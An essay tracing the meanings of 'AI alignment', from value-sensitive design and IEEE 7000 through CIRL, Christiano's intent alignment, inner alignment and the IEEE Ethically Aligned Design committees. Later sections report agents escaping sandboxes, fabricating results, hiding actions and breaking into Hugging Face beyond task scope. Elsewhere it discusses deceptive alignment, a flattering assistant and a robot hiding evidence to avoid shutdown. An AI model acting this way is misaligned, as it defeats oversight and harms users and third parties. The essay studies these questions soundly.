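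Two companies could both conform to IEEE 7000 and build products with opposing values. Spiekermann and Winkler recount that in 2017, Amazon's Alexa in the United States answered "I am so sad" by saying it wished it had arms to cuddle the user. An assistant from the Russian company Yandex replied, "No one said life is a fun event." One answer favours compassion and the other toughness. Either company could have consulted its users, ranked its values and kept a perfect register. A certificate of the kind John Havens hoped for would show how the company had made its choice, but a buyer might still think the choice was wrong.

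Spiekermann and Winkler accept that nobody can fully measure whether a product achieves its values, since one user may appreciate a privacy feature that another never notices. They recommend collecting users' stories as well as figures. They argue that the register is objective proof of the engineers' intention to do good, but that is weaker evidence than good results. In the standards sense, the makers of an aligned system have to show that it actually follows people's values, and the thresholds and the checks after launch matter more for showing this than the signatures do.

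### Disputes over whose values count

The procedure depends on a complete list of stakeholders. If the assistant's designers forget visiting carers, the register will contain nothing about them, and an auditor who checks only whether the register is complete won't notice the omission. Manders-Huits (2011) made a similar criticism of value-sensitive design, arguing that it gives designers no clear guidance on identifying stakeholders. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviews 37 studies that applied the method to AI and finds that researchers rarely explain how they applied it.

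Value-based engineering offers a partial answer. Spiekermann and Winkler want companies to include critics of the product, organisations that speak for minorities, and representatives from each region where they sell it. They admit that such people may be hard to attract and may need to be paid. Their telemedicine company had a budget for five people and little power to set terms, even with its video supplier.

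Stakeholders may also want incompatible things. If a resident falls and can't reach the device or speak clearly, a microphone that always records could save her life, but it would also record her carer's private phone calls. In value-sensitive design, the team tries to balance such values and keep them all intact, which a better design sometimes makes possible. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* recounts van de Poel's example of the Oosterschelde, a sea inlet in the Netherlands that engineers first planned to close off with a dam. Fishermen and environmental groups objected that this would destroy the saltwater habitat, so the engineers built a barrier that closes only in severe weather. The assistant's makers could similarly add a sensor that detects falls without recording speech. It might miss some falls, however, so someone would still have to decide how many missed falls are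 acceptable to protect carers' privacy.

Value-based engineering ranks values instead of balancing them. Spiekermann and Winkler rely on the German philosopher Max Scheler, who held that values exist independently of anyone's opinion and form a natural hierarchy. Respect ranks above efficiency, for example, because people want respect for its own sake and efficiency only for what it brings. This ranking helps when one of the values is merely a means, but much less with safety and privacy, which many people value for their own sake. According to a 2021 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Scheler's theory is also little known in the English-speaking world and may clash with the values of an organisation or its staff.

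The published accounts give no rule for deciding whose ranking of values wins when people continue to disagree. In the telemedicine case, the researchers identified 14 core values and advised the chief executive to put knowledge first, which would have made the service a place where doctors help each other with difficult cases. He preferred equality, which called for a help desk that would refer any patient to a good specialist, and his choice prevailed.

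The process has some safeguards. Executives have to endorse their priorities openly, representatives should broadly support those priorities, and human-rights agreements limit what they can be. Leaders should also be willing to abandon a product on ethical grounds. But the company still pays for the process, runs it and makes the final decisions.

The stakeholders had warned that the service depended on doctors' support and that ranking doctors could create distrust, but the chief executive did not want to hear it. He spent another year in talks with doctors' associations, which declined to cooperate, and then gave up the ranking. The case suggests that the method can reveal real problems and that a manager can ignore them. The telemedicine study and the others that Spiekermann and Winkler cite come largely from Spiekermann's own university, so they offer little independent evidence of how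 well the method works elsewhere, though they include some outside opinion. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated that the method would change 80 to 85% of how one designs a system, and said he would use it again.

A more philosophical criticism is that learning what people value does not establish what designers ought to do. Residents might be happy for the device to record their carers, but that would not settle whether it should. According to Cociancig and Heuer, Manders-Huits thought value-sensitive design risked confusing the two questions because it uses empirical findings to guide moral decisions without committing to an ethical theory. *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019) notes Borning and Muller's 2012 objection that the method leaned towards Western, liberal values.

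Friedman and her co-author David Hendry defend value-sensitive design's lack of an ethical theory. They argue that moral philosophers disagree, and that designers can add whichever theory suits the case. One researcher used the ethics of care to design healthcare robots. Spiekermann and Winkler think that this leaves too much to intuition, and that designers who only list benefits and harms are using utilitarianism without realising it. They intend their three questions to correct this. They grant that all three theories belong to the Western canon, but reply that virtue and duty also matter in other traditions, such as Confucianism, and that the fourth question covers local traditions.

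### Systems that learn

The assistant's requirements depend on the device continuing to behave as it did in the tests, but a system that learns may change. Suppose the company keeps training the assistant on conversations that residents rated highly. Residents like being agreed with, so the assistant gradually learns to agree with them, even when one decides to skip her heart tablets. The help line, the microphone switch and the offers to call a friend all still pass their tests, and no test detects the change because nobody thought to write a requirement about flattery.

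Umbrello and van de Poel say that learning can "disembody" a value that designers had built into a system. They give the example of an imaginary tax office that trains a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to pick out tax returns for inspection. To keep the program free of bias, the designers remove ethnicity from the data, and then postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The program could still learn bias from officials' past decisions or from unrepresentative data. Even if the designers deal with those problems, it may end up following a biased rule that nobody wrote and that is hard to detect.

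"Mapping Value Sensitive Design onto AI for Social Good Principles" proposes three changes to value-sensitive design, one of which is to add principles made for AI, such as testing a system in small steps and explaining its purpose, and use them as the norms in van de Poel's hierarchy.

Another approach is to separate values that the design should promote as far as possible from values that it must respect as limits. For the voice assistant, companionship might be a value to promote and privacy a limit. This gives a team a clearer way to handle some conflicts, although people still have to agree on which values belong in which group.

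The most relevant change for learned behaviour is to continue the process for as long as the system is in use, monitoring it and redesigning it when something goes wrong. In the tax example, designers could also train the program for both fairness and the number of frauds it detects, and sometimes they should avoid a particular learning technique.

Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate their method with an app that Germany's public health institute launched in April 2020 to collect health data from volunteers' smartwatches. Engineers can protect privacy with technical measures such as pseudonyms. But employers might start to require staff to use such an app, or people might feel safe and stop keeping their distance, and designers can hardly predict such effects without trying the app out. They therefore recommend trials of increasing size, as with new medicines. Umbrello and van de Poel applied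 their method to the app only after its release, so the example does not test the method.

Monitoring would help with the flattering assistant only if somebody thought to look for flattery, or if a resident or relative noticed it and complained. It shortens how long an unforeseen problem can last, but does not guarantee that anyone will find the problem.

Researchers also rarely repeat their investigations. Of the 37 AI studies that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed, 21 included all three types of investigation, but only one reported going through any design phase again. In Winkler and Spiekermann's earlier review of projects outside AI, the figure was four out of 17. Only one of the 37 studies mentioned generative AI. Cociancig and Heuer also found that researchers used the method in the same way whatever type of AI they were studying. That is partly because the review excluded studies that had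 altered the method, so it can't show whether adaptations like Umbrello and van de Poel's work better.

### How often these writers used the word "alignment"

The noun "alignment" is rare in the main accounts of these methods. Spiekermann and Winkler did not use it when they explained IEEE 7000 in 2022, nor did Umbrello and van de Poel when they adapted value-sensitive design to machine learning, although both pairs used the verb "align" in passing. They usually wrote "value-based", "value sensitive" and "ethical".

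The standard uses the verb "align" with several objects. According to the introduction to the ISO/IEC/IEEE edition, examining ethical concerns lets manufacturers align products with "the results valued by acquirers, consumers, and users", a list that leaves out indirect stakeholders. A later passage is about aligning the work of managers and engineers with stakeholders' expectations, and the scope statement refers to aligning innovation management, system design and software engineering. "Ethically aligned design" is one of the standard's keywords, and Spiekermann and Winkler gave that name to the phase in which a team turns its chosen values into a design. It is also the title of IEEE's broader guidance, whose second version recommended value-based design methods.

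Later writers used the noun "alignment" more freely. In 2021 *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, an article about robots that care for elderly people, used "top-down alignment" to mean starting from an official list of AI values, and argued that "AI alignment" also requires consulting stakeholders. Cociancig and Heuer begin their 2026 review by describing value-sensitive design as a way to bring about the alignment of technology with societal and ethical values. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) treats research on value-sensitive AI and on AI alignment as a single growing body of work. By then "AI alignment" was an established term in machine learning, where these writers may well have picked it up.

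These examples suggest that the people who worked out the engineering-standards meaning of "aligned AI" in most detail seldom used the word "alignment" at the time, so a search for that word would miss much of their work. There are too few examples to show how common the word was across the field.

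## How catastrophic-risk research narrowed the meaning to an AI system's goals

IEEE 7000 makes little use of the noun "alignment", whereas catastrophic-risk researchers made it the name of their field and kept changing what it covered. In 2014, Russell wrote about objectives that match the values of the human race. By 2019, some researchers were also using the word for a match between a trained program and its training objective, whatever that objective was.

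### When an objective leaves something out

Much of the concern about goals rests on Russell's 2014 argument that an optimiser will often push whatever its objective omits to an extreme.

Suppose an aid agency's lorry holds 10 crates, *x* of food and *y* of water, so *x* + *y* = 10. People need both, so let the true value of a load be *x* times *y*. The best load is five crates of each, which is worth 25. If the agency tells a loading program only to maximise *x*, the program picks *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, and the load is worth 0. The program leaves out water only because each crate of it would take a place that a crate of food could fill.

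The damage depends on how badly people need what the objective omits. If food and water could replace each other, making the true value *x* + *y*, every full load would be worth 10 and the omission would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out the general condition. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that contains only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. They first proved that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute further, use the freed resources for something in its objective and get a higher score.

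An attribute can reach its minimum without leaving the human worse off overall, so they also proved when the human does end up worse off. The human's utility is certain to fall below any given level if an omitted attribute can drop far enough and gains elsewhere can never make up for an unlimited loss of one attribute. Mathematically, the condition is that for every utility level *u*, the set of achievable states worth at least *u* is closed and bounded. If this condition fails, some incomplete objectives do not guarantee such a loss.

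Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement into the objective because those are easier to measure. In the simulation, total utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens with any other pair of attributes in the objective.

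The lorry follows this pattern too. A load of one crate of food and nine of water is worth 9. As the program swaps water for food, the value rises to 25 at five crates of each, then falls to 0. Someone who checked only the first few swaps would think the objective was working well. One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to let the human revise the objective at regular intervals. An official who checked the lorry when it held five crates of each could tell the program to stop.

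An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses objectives that reward a stepping stone as well as the final goal. In its main example, reaching the final goal earns the agent a large reward, but it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the objective adds even a small reward for the stepping stone, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying there forever. For instance, a machine that manages someone's retirement savings might never let her retire if its designers had added a small reward for money in the bank.

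These proofs apply to idealised agents that fully optimise the objective they receive. They do not show whether a trained AI system behaves like such an agent, a question researchers took up later.

### A game in which only the human knows the goal

If nobody can write down a complete objective, designers might do better not to give a machine a fixed one. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell turned this idea into what they called a formal definition of the value alignment problem.

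Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences. The human knows θ. The robot knows only how likely each possible value is, and has to learn more from what the human does. Formally, a CIRL game is

*M* = ⟨*S*, {*A*ᴴ, *A*ᴿ}, *T*, {Θ, *R*}, *P*₀, γ⟩

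Here *S* is the set of possible states of the world, and *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot. *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions. Θ is the set of possible values of θ, and *R* is the shared reward function. *P*₀ gives the probabilities of the starting state and of θ, and γ makes later rewards count for less.

In the paper's example, a human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

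Suppose the robot knows that the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. If she makes one of each, the average is 1/2. The robot does best to act as if the average were the true value:

| Robot's choice | Expected reward after two staples (average θ = 1/6) | Expected reward after one of each (average θ = 1/2) |
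|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 75 | 45 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| 90 paperclips | 15 | 45 |

The human also has a reason to teach. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples, and the robot assumes she makes whatever she likes best at the moment. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will learn only that θ is below 0.5 and will make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each loses her 0.02 at first but gains her 4.1 later. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals by watching her act as if she were alone, does not account for this kind of teaching.

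Uncertainty about θ may also make a machine easier to switch off. In Russell's slides for *AI: The Story So Far*, a robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. A robot that is unsure what people want can infer that a human will switch it off only if doing so better serves what people want, which is also the robot's aim. The argument assumes that the human judges correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a similarly strong assumption about people's rationality. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later relaxed that assumption.

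CIRL defined value alignment precisely, but only for one person. The paper's abstract refers to the values of "the humans in its environment", while the definition has a single human with a single, unchanging θ. Other people matter only to the extent that she cares about them. If her staple factory polluted a neighbour's well and she did not mind, a robot that played the game perfectly would let the pollution continue. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called a version with several humans who want different things an interesting extension. By 2018, Malik and colleagues stated the goal as AI systems that act on "their human user's objectives".

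The researchers knew that people disagree. Russell's slides describe humans as "heterogeneous", and he told Noema magazine, in *Human-Compatible AI*, that nobody he knew in alignment expected to install one universal set of values in a machine. But the mathematics of 2016 could not represent this disagreement.

### Russell's reading and MIRI's

MIRI's definition was much broader than Russell's because MIRI cared about outcomes as well as what a machine pursues. Yudkowsky used "AI alignment theory" for all research on getting good outcomes from advanced AI, including the debate over how fast an AI might gain abilities once it passed certain thresholds. He treated "good" as a placeholder for ideas still under discussion. His version of the field also included the open question of whose values should count.

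Building a machine that sincerely defers to people but is too clumsy to avoid a disaster would solve Russell's value alignment problem but not MIRI's.

Christiano later objected that the broad definition excluded almost nothing, because most people in AI think their work helps produce good outcomes. Research on AI ethics, or on making AI more capable, would count as alignment if it made future systems better for the world. Under MIRI's broadest definition, much of the ethics-standards community's work was alignment research too.

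In practice, MIRI used the term more narrowly than it had defined it. According to the account from inside MIRI, its researchers came to use "aligned" to mean roughly "aimable", describing an AI that reliably does a particular job without side effects. Their standard example was having an AI produce two strawberries that are identical down to the cell, without anything strange or disruptive happening. They deliberately chose a task with almost no moral content. They had come to expect that AI would advance too quickly for anyone to work out what humanity as a whole wants, so they thought the first powerful system should do something limited that kept other AI systems from destroying the world. Finding out what humanity wants remained the long-term goal, but a researcher could work on the strawberry problem for years without considering it.

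### Christiano's definition: trying to do what the operator wants

Christiano gave the best-known narrow definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (April 2018), where an AI system A is aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this property "intent alignment", for example on the podcast AXRP (2021).

The important word is "trying". Christiano compared the system to a human assistant who works as hard as possible for an employer. The assistant might buy apples because she believes her employer likes them, when he prefers oranges. She is still aligned, since she is trying to get him what he wants. More knowledge would make her a better assistant but not a more aligned one. She would also still be aligned if she misjudged whether to ask him first, a decision that should depend on how much the fruit matters and how much he dislikes interruptions.

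This definition excluded competence, which MIRI's focus on outcomes had included, and any method that makes a badly motivated system harmless, such as locking it in a secure computer. Christiano also excluded the problem of "figuring out which thing is right". He had previously used "alignment" for building systems that share human values, including efforts to clarify those values. Under the new definition, an aligned system tries to work out what its operator wants, whether or not that is good.

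He left out the other problems because he thought many of them were much less urgent and expected them to need completely different techniques. He said he had no strong view on whether "alignment" should refer to this problem, but he wanted some term that did. He also admitted that the definition was very imprecise, because nobody knew exactly what it means for a machine to try, or how to define precisely what a person wants.

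How people define alignment affects how they understand estimates of risk. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano discussed a figure of 10% for the risk from AI and warned that it left out most of what people normally worry about. It counted only cases where people tried to build an AI that did what they wanted and the AI "wasn't even trying". A reader who took it as his estimate for every kind of AI catastrophe would think he was more optimistic than he was.

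Christiano's definition did not replace the others at once. In a December 2018 survey, *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, Carroll found no single accepted definition but reported that Christiano's had gained a fair amount of support. Even Christiano did not always define alignment in terms of a single operator. In the AXRP interview he spoke of an AI doing "what we want", and his example of misalignment was a machine that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. Whether "we" means the company that runs the AI or the human race makes no difference when the AI's goals conflict with everyone's, but it matters a great deal when the company and other people disagree.

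### Outer and inner alignment

Christiano had pointed out that a machine may not be trying to do what its training rewarded. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) based a new distinction on this point in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

Programmers choose a training objective for a modern AI system instead of writing its behaviour by hand, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system's parameters until it scores well on that objective. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that the resulting system may itself be an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score highly on some objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is designed for a purpose but is not an optimiser, because it does not search for anything. If a trained system contains such a search, its internal objective is whatever happened to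 produce good scores in training.

A mismatch can then occur in two places. The outer alignment problem is to make the training objective match what the programmers intend. The inner alignment problem is to make the system's internal objective match the training objective. If the aid agency trained a loading program to maximise food, and the program came to pursue exactly that objective, it would have inner alignment without outer alignment.

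The paper's example of the reverse is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. Its reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, which matches what the programmers want. But every door in training is red. An agent that seeks red things gets the same perfect score as one that seeks doors, so the programmers cannot tell from the scores which one they have. When they put the agent into a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, it may find its way to a red object instead of a door.

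Hubinger and colleagues also compared training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people have other goals and some decide not to have children. They offered this only as a suggestive analogy. They were more worried that a capable system might understand its training objective and pursue it only as a means to some other end, scoring well only while that served the other end. They called this deceptive alignment, and in 2019 their case for it was theoretical. They also left open whether a given system contains an internal objective.

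By this point the definitions hardly mentioned people. Outer alignment refers to the intentions of the programmers, who may be neither the system's operators nor the people it affects. Inner alignment compares two mathematical functions and doesn't mention people at all. A system trained to deny loans to a minority would be inner-aligned if it adopted that goal. Hubinger and colleagues defined the term this way to isolate a technical failure that could ruin a well-meant project as easily as a bad one.

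### Can a system be aligned and unjust?

The main argument for the narrow meaning is that everyone needs the narrow problem solved. A utilitarian, a Catholic and a libertarian would give a powerful AI different instructions, but none of them would get what they asked for if the AI pursued a different goal. Researchers can work on this problem without first settling which moral view is right. They can also test a solution more easily, because programmers know what they intended, as in the maze example.

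A system can meet Christiano's definition of intent alignment and still serve a terrible purpose. Suppose a government asks an AI to identify a newspaper's anonymous sources so that the police can arrest them. An AI that does its best to help is intent-aligned with the government. One that refuses is misaligned with the government, although it may be aligned with the company that built it. Value-sensitive design would require a team to consider the interests of the sources as indirect stakeholders, but Christiano's definition does not.

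Christiano could reply that he never offered alignment as a complete account of good AI. This is a fair defence of his definition but a less convincing defence of research priorities, because someone who expects powerful operators to misuse AI may not welcome a technique that makes AI serve them more faithfully. According to the account from inside MIRI, Yudkowsky was also uneasy about the narrow meaning. He feared it would suggest to idealistic young researchers that alignment was about making AI useful to powerful people, and that they should look elsewhere if they wanted AI to be good for the world.

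More recent critics also object that the narrow meaning directs attention to one system at a time. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that systems each aligned with their own target can still do serious harm together, through competition or their combined effect on institutions. He still would not call every bad outcome misalignment. If an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, its makers would have had good reason to call that AI aligned. It would be odd to withdraw that verdict decades later because transformers had turned out to harm society. Großmann wants people to set the target beforehand and judge the system against it. This makes claims of alignment testable, but it also means that a finding of alignment is little evidence of whether a system is good for society.

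### Research on goals in 2025 and 2026

Evidence that AI systems act against their users' intentions now includes observed incidents as well as theory. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR counted 44 cases of agents deliberately doing something their users did not want, such as escaping from restricted computing environments, making up results or hiding what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models for the report.

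In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that the AI was in a sense only doing what it was told, since OpenAI had told it to answer the question, but argues that misalignment was always going to work like this. This is another example of the omitted-variables argument, in which the missing variable is other companies' security.

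In recorded reasoning that Großmann quotes, one agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and decided to continue because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. If the record reflects what drove the agent, the agent understood what people wanted and did something else, so it was misaligned by Christiano's definition as well as Russell's.

None of this shows that AI systems are likely to develop goals that would lead to catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), published the month before the Hugging Face incident, argues that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to what the catastrophic scenarios require, and that many cases involve very simple systems. One such system learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they open, a mistake that any current language model could explain. The incident weakens the point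 about simple systems, because the agent could tell its action was unintended and went ahead anyway. It does not refute the rest of the argument, since breaking into a company to pass a test is far from trying to take over the world.

Advanced systems might also fail without pursuing any consistent goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by dividing models' errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a consistent error, as if it were aiming at the wrong target. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is equally far off each time, but its average answer is correct, so its errors are all variance.

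Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. The effect of model size differed between experiments, but in several, larger models were less consistent than smaller ones. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They think this makes it relatively more important to study badly chosen objectives and how models exploit them. Their results are evidence against the view that AI is a single-minded optimiser, but an inconsistent system can still do great damage, and an average over many tasks does not rule out a few persistent bad aims.

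Researchers have continued to redefine "alignment". *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used in training. Its example is that a car should "drive safely and comfortably", which nobody knows how to express fully as a training objective. This definition is close to Russell's 2014 position, except that it describes the true objective simply as what "we" care about.

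*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moves the meaning back towards results. In its example, a user asks an agent to make an online shop retry payments that time out. The shop's records show that timed-out payments have usually gone through already, so an agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice. Liu and colleagues call an agent "outcome aligned" if it uses the project to discover requirements, such as avoiding double charges, and satisfies them before the user knows about them. This resembles CIRL, in which the robot also treats what the human does as evidence about what she wants. But Liu and colleagues, unlike Christiano, include competence in alignment, so an agent that tries hard but overlooks the records fails their test.

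Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks in which the user knew only part of what was needed and the agent could find out the rest. The success rates of eight leading models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with these partial instructions than with complete ones. Telling models to treat the instruction as evidence, instead of following it literally, improved their scores by 16 to 34 points, but they still did worse than with complete instructions. The researchers found that most failures came from poor use of the evidence, such as never opening the decisive record, and not from an inability to do the work.

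The shop's customers never speak to the agent, so they are what value-sensitive design calls indirect stakeholders. Liu and colleagues' test protects them from being charged twice because the project requires charging each order once. If the shop's owner had wanted to charge customers twice, the requirements would have been different, and an agent could have cheated customers and still been outcome aligned.

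## Two meanings in one IEEE document, 2016 to 2019

People from both communities wrote chapters for IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), the first version of the Global Initiative's guidance, which came out on 13 December as a draft for public comment. One of its eight main chapters is about building a community's values into machines. Another is about superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at least as well as a human in many different areas. The committees for these two chapters both wrote about alignment, but they meant different relationships by it.

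Nobody had to reconcile the two meanings. IEEE stated in capital letters that the document was not an IEEE standard, and called its advice "candidate recommendations". Each committee drafted its own chapter, and IEEE warned that even members of the same committee might not agree on everything in their chapter.

The usage varies from the start. The executive summary first calls for technologies that are "aligned to humans in terms of our moral values and ethical principles", which describes a product. Two paragraphs later, it calls for the creation of these technologies to align with the values of users and society, which describes a process. The chapter on design methods recommends "values-aligned" system design and refers readers to Friedman's and Spiekermann's work.

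### Who sat on the committees

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute chaired the superintelligence committee. Its six members included Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Carrick Flynn of the Future of Humanity Institute.

The values committee was much larger, with 25 members, mainly robotics researchers and computer scientists. Francesca Rossi and AJung Moon, who had co-founded a think tank on robot ethics, chaired it. Bourgon also belonged to this committee, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Stuart Russell was on the autonomous weapons committee, which Mallah chaired. Two researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk helped write the general principles.

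A lack of contact between the committees therefore doesn't explain why they differed over "alignment". But the membership lists don't show who drafted which sentence, or whether anyone compared the chapters before publication.

### Following a community's norms

The values committee gave designers three tasks: identify the norms of the community a machine will serve, build those norms into the machine, and evaluate how well the machine's norms match the community's. It chose norms because it thought nobody yet knew how to represent a value inside a computer. A norm is easier to represent because it tells an agent how to act in a given context. The committee expected that a machine following a community's whole network of norms would also reflect the community's values, even if no part of its program corresponded to a value.

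The committee did not think any single set of norms would suit every machine. A self-driving car needs different norms from a healthcare robot, and families and nations differ in what they expect. Designers can look up laws, but people express most social norms through behaviour, language and custom, so the committee wanted researchers to study and document those norms.

When norms also conflict with each other, the committee recommended that a machine follow the priorities of its intended users, even if the designer, manufacturer or client would choose others. This is more demanding than the later IEEE 7000, under which a company's executives endorse the ranking of values. The committee also wanted designers to write down their reasoning so that an outsider could follow it.

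The committee's advice on whose values to put first was less clear. It favoured values that the larger stakeholder groups share, but it also called for special attention to vulnerable people, who may be few. It defined vulnerability broadly enough to include a factory worker next to a 400-pound robot, because the robot is so much stronger. The committee wanted vulnerable people to take part in the design, but gave no rule for cases where they and the majority disagree.

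The committee's main comment on the word "alignment" is in its discussion of evaluation, where it argued that people and machines may need compatible norms instead of identical ones. For example, people expect a nurse to express emotion in ways they don't expect of a robot. They might expect a robot to destroy itself to save a patient, but they wouldn't ask that of a nurse. The committee therefore thought that compatibility might be a better goal than alignment, which "suggests primarily a similarity structure".

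This is a good objection to copying human norms into machines, but it does not apply to the goal sense of "aligned". A person can want a robot to behave unlike a person, and a robot that tries to behave that way is aligned with that wish. Russell had made a similar point with his example of a robot that learns its owner values coffee without wanting any itself.

The committee did not keep to its preference. A page later, it wrote about testing whether human and machine norms were compatible, and added "so-called value alignment or compliance" in brackets. Two pages after that, it dropped the "so-called" and recommended that regulators work with users, developers and designers to define a minimum level of value alignment. A third party would have to be able to check this level before anyone deployed the machine.

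The committee admitted that no agreed way existed to certify that a machine follows human norms, and that even the machine's designers could not guarantee it. It suggested trials in which members of the community use the machine safely, tests that try to make the machine fail, and a recorder like an aircraft's black box. It also wanted evaluation to continue after release.

The same chapter lists "value alignment", "friendly AI", "machine ethics" and "artificial morality" among eight names for a single field. By then, MIRI had given up the name "Friendly AI" and thought "value alignment" too narrow a name for its own subject. The chapter mentions neither fact, although MIRI's chief operating officer was on the committee.

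### Serving the operators' interests

The superintelligence committee began with the objective function. It described a system as more capable if it can optimise more complex objectives, with greater autonomy, across more kinds of task. It argued that a badly specified objective becomes more dangerous as a system becomes more capable, citing Bostrom, Yudkowsky and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. For example, a system might take control of its reward signal or fail when conditions differ from those in its training. The committee also cited arguments that capable systems will by default try to acquire resources and preserve themselves.

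The committee used "align" when it discussed how such systems are built. It thought some kinds of AI system would probably be much harder than others to "align with the interests of the operators", and almost the same phrase appears in MIRI's second research agenda, which the chapter cites. The committee compared the hardest cases to the human brain, which evolution produced by keeping whatever worked. Anyone who wanted to rebuild a brain so that it could be trusted with unchecked power would first have to understand it, and an AI system produced by pure trial and error might be just as hard to correct. The committee expected real systems to fall somewhere between that extreme and a perfectly rational system that people could understand.

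The committee advised developers to start with a method that leads to an easily aligned system, because they may be unable to switch later. Its example was the programming language C, whose creators marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. This saved memory but made programs vulnerable to buffer overflows, in which too much input spills into neighbouring memory. Decades later, buffer overflows were still among the most common and damaging software flaws.

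The committee also distinguished a system that does no harm from one that has no reason to do harm. It would not call a system "safe by design" if the system had strong incentives to manipulate its operators and only restrictions on its actions prevented it. The committee recommended restrictions and monitors only as a backup in case the design failed. It also wanted systems to be corrigible, as Soares and colleagues had defined the term.

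### The two chapters compared

| Question | Values committee | Superintelligence committee |
|---|---|---|
| What should match? | The norms that the machine follows | What a highly capable system has an incentive to do |
| Whose wishes or standards should it match? | Those of the community it serves, especially its users | The interests of its operators |
| How could anyone check? | Trials with users, records of the machine's behaviour, and checks by a third party | Tools and theory that explain how the system reasons, supported by safe test environments and review boards |

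One of the values committee's references shows how far apart the two approaches could be. The committee pointed readers to opinion polls on care robots, including one on whether a robot should bring an alcoholic a drink. Respondents' answers depended on who owned the robot. For the values committee, this result is evidence of a norm, and a designer could follow it by building a robot that checks who its owner is before fetching the drink.

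The superintelligence committee would have looked for other faults. Suppose a care home trains the robot to keep patients content, and the robot learns that nurses switch it off whenever they find empty bottles, so it starts hiding them. The robot is now deceiving its operators and avoiding shutdown, even if everyone in the community approves of serving the drinks. A robot could also match its operator's interests but break the community's norms, if it obeyed its owner and accepted every correction while serving drinks that the patient's family and most of the public thought it should refuse.

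The committees agreed more about practical measures. Both wanted to know how a system reaches its decisions and wanted people other than its developers to examine it. The values committee looked to regulators for this, while the superintelligence committee proposed review boards of impartial experts, who would step in if a system greatly outperformed expectations, improved itself rapidly or resisted correction.

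The two committees placed different weight on trials. The superintelligence committee warned that a system might behave well in a small test environment but badly in the wider world or after a sudden gain in ability. The values committee proposed to deal with surprises by evaluating a machine throughout its life. That works for a care robot, which its makers can recall, but it would not help with the kind of disaster Bostrom had in mind, after which nobody could try again.

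The superintelligence committee thought that serving the operators was not enough, and urged researchers to find designs that would lead to good outcomes "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team" and to depend as little as possible on the operators' virtue. This is in tension with the aim of aligning a system with its operators' interests, since a system that faithfully serves cruel operators will act cruelly.

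The committee dealt with the tension partly by asking developers to accept a moral rule from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: people should develop superintelligence only to benefit humanity as a whole and to serve widely shared ethical ideals. The rule applies to developers, and the committee did not include it in the meaning of "align". Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment made a similar separation explicit.

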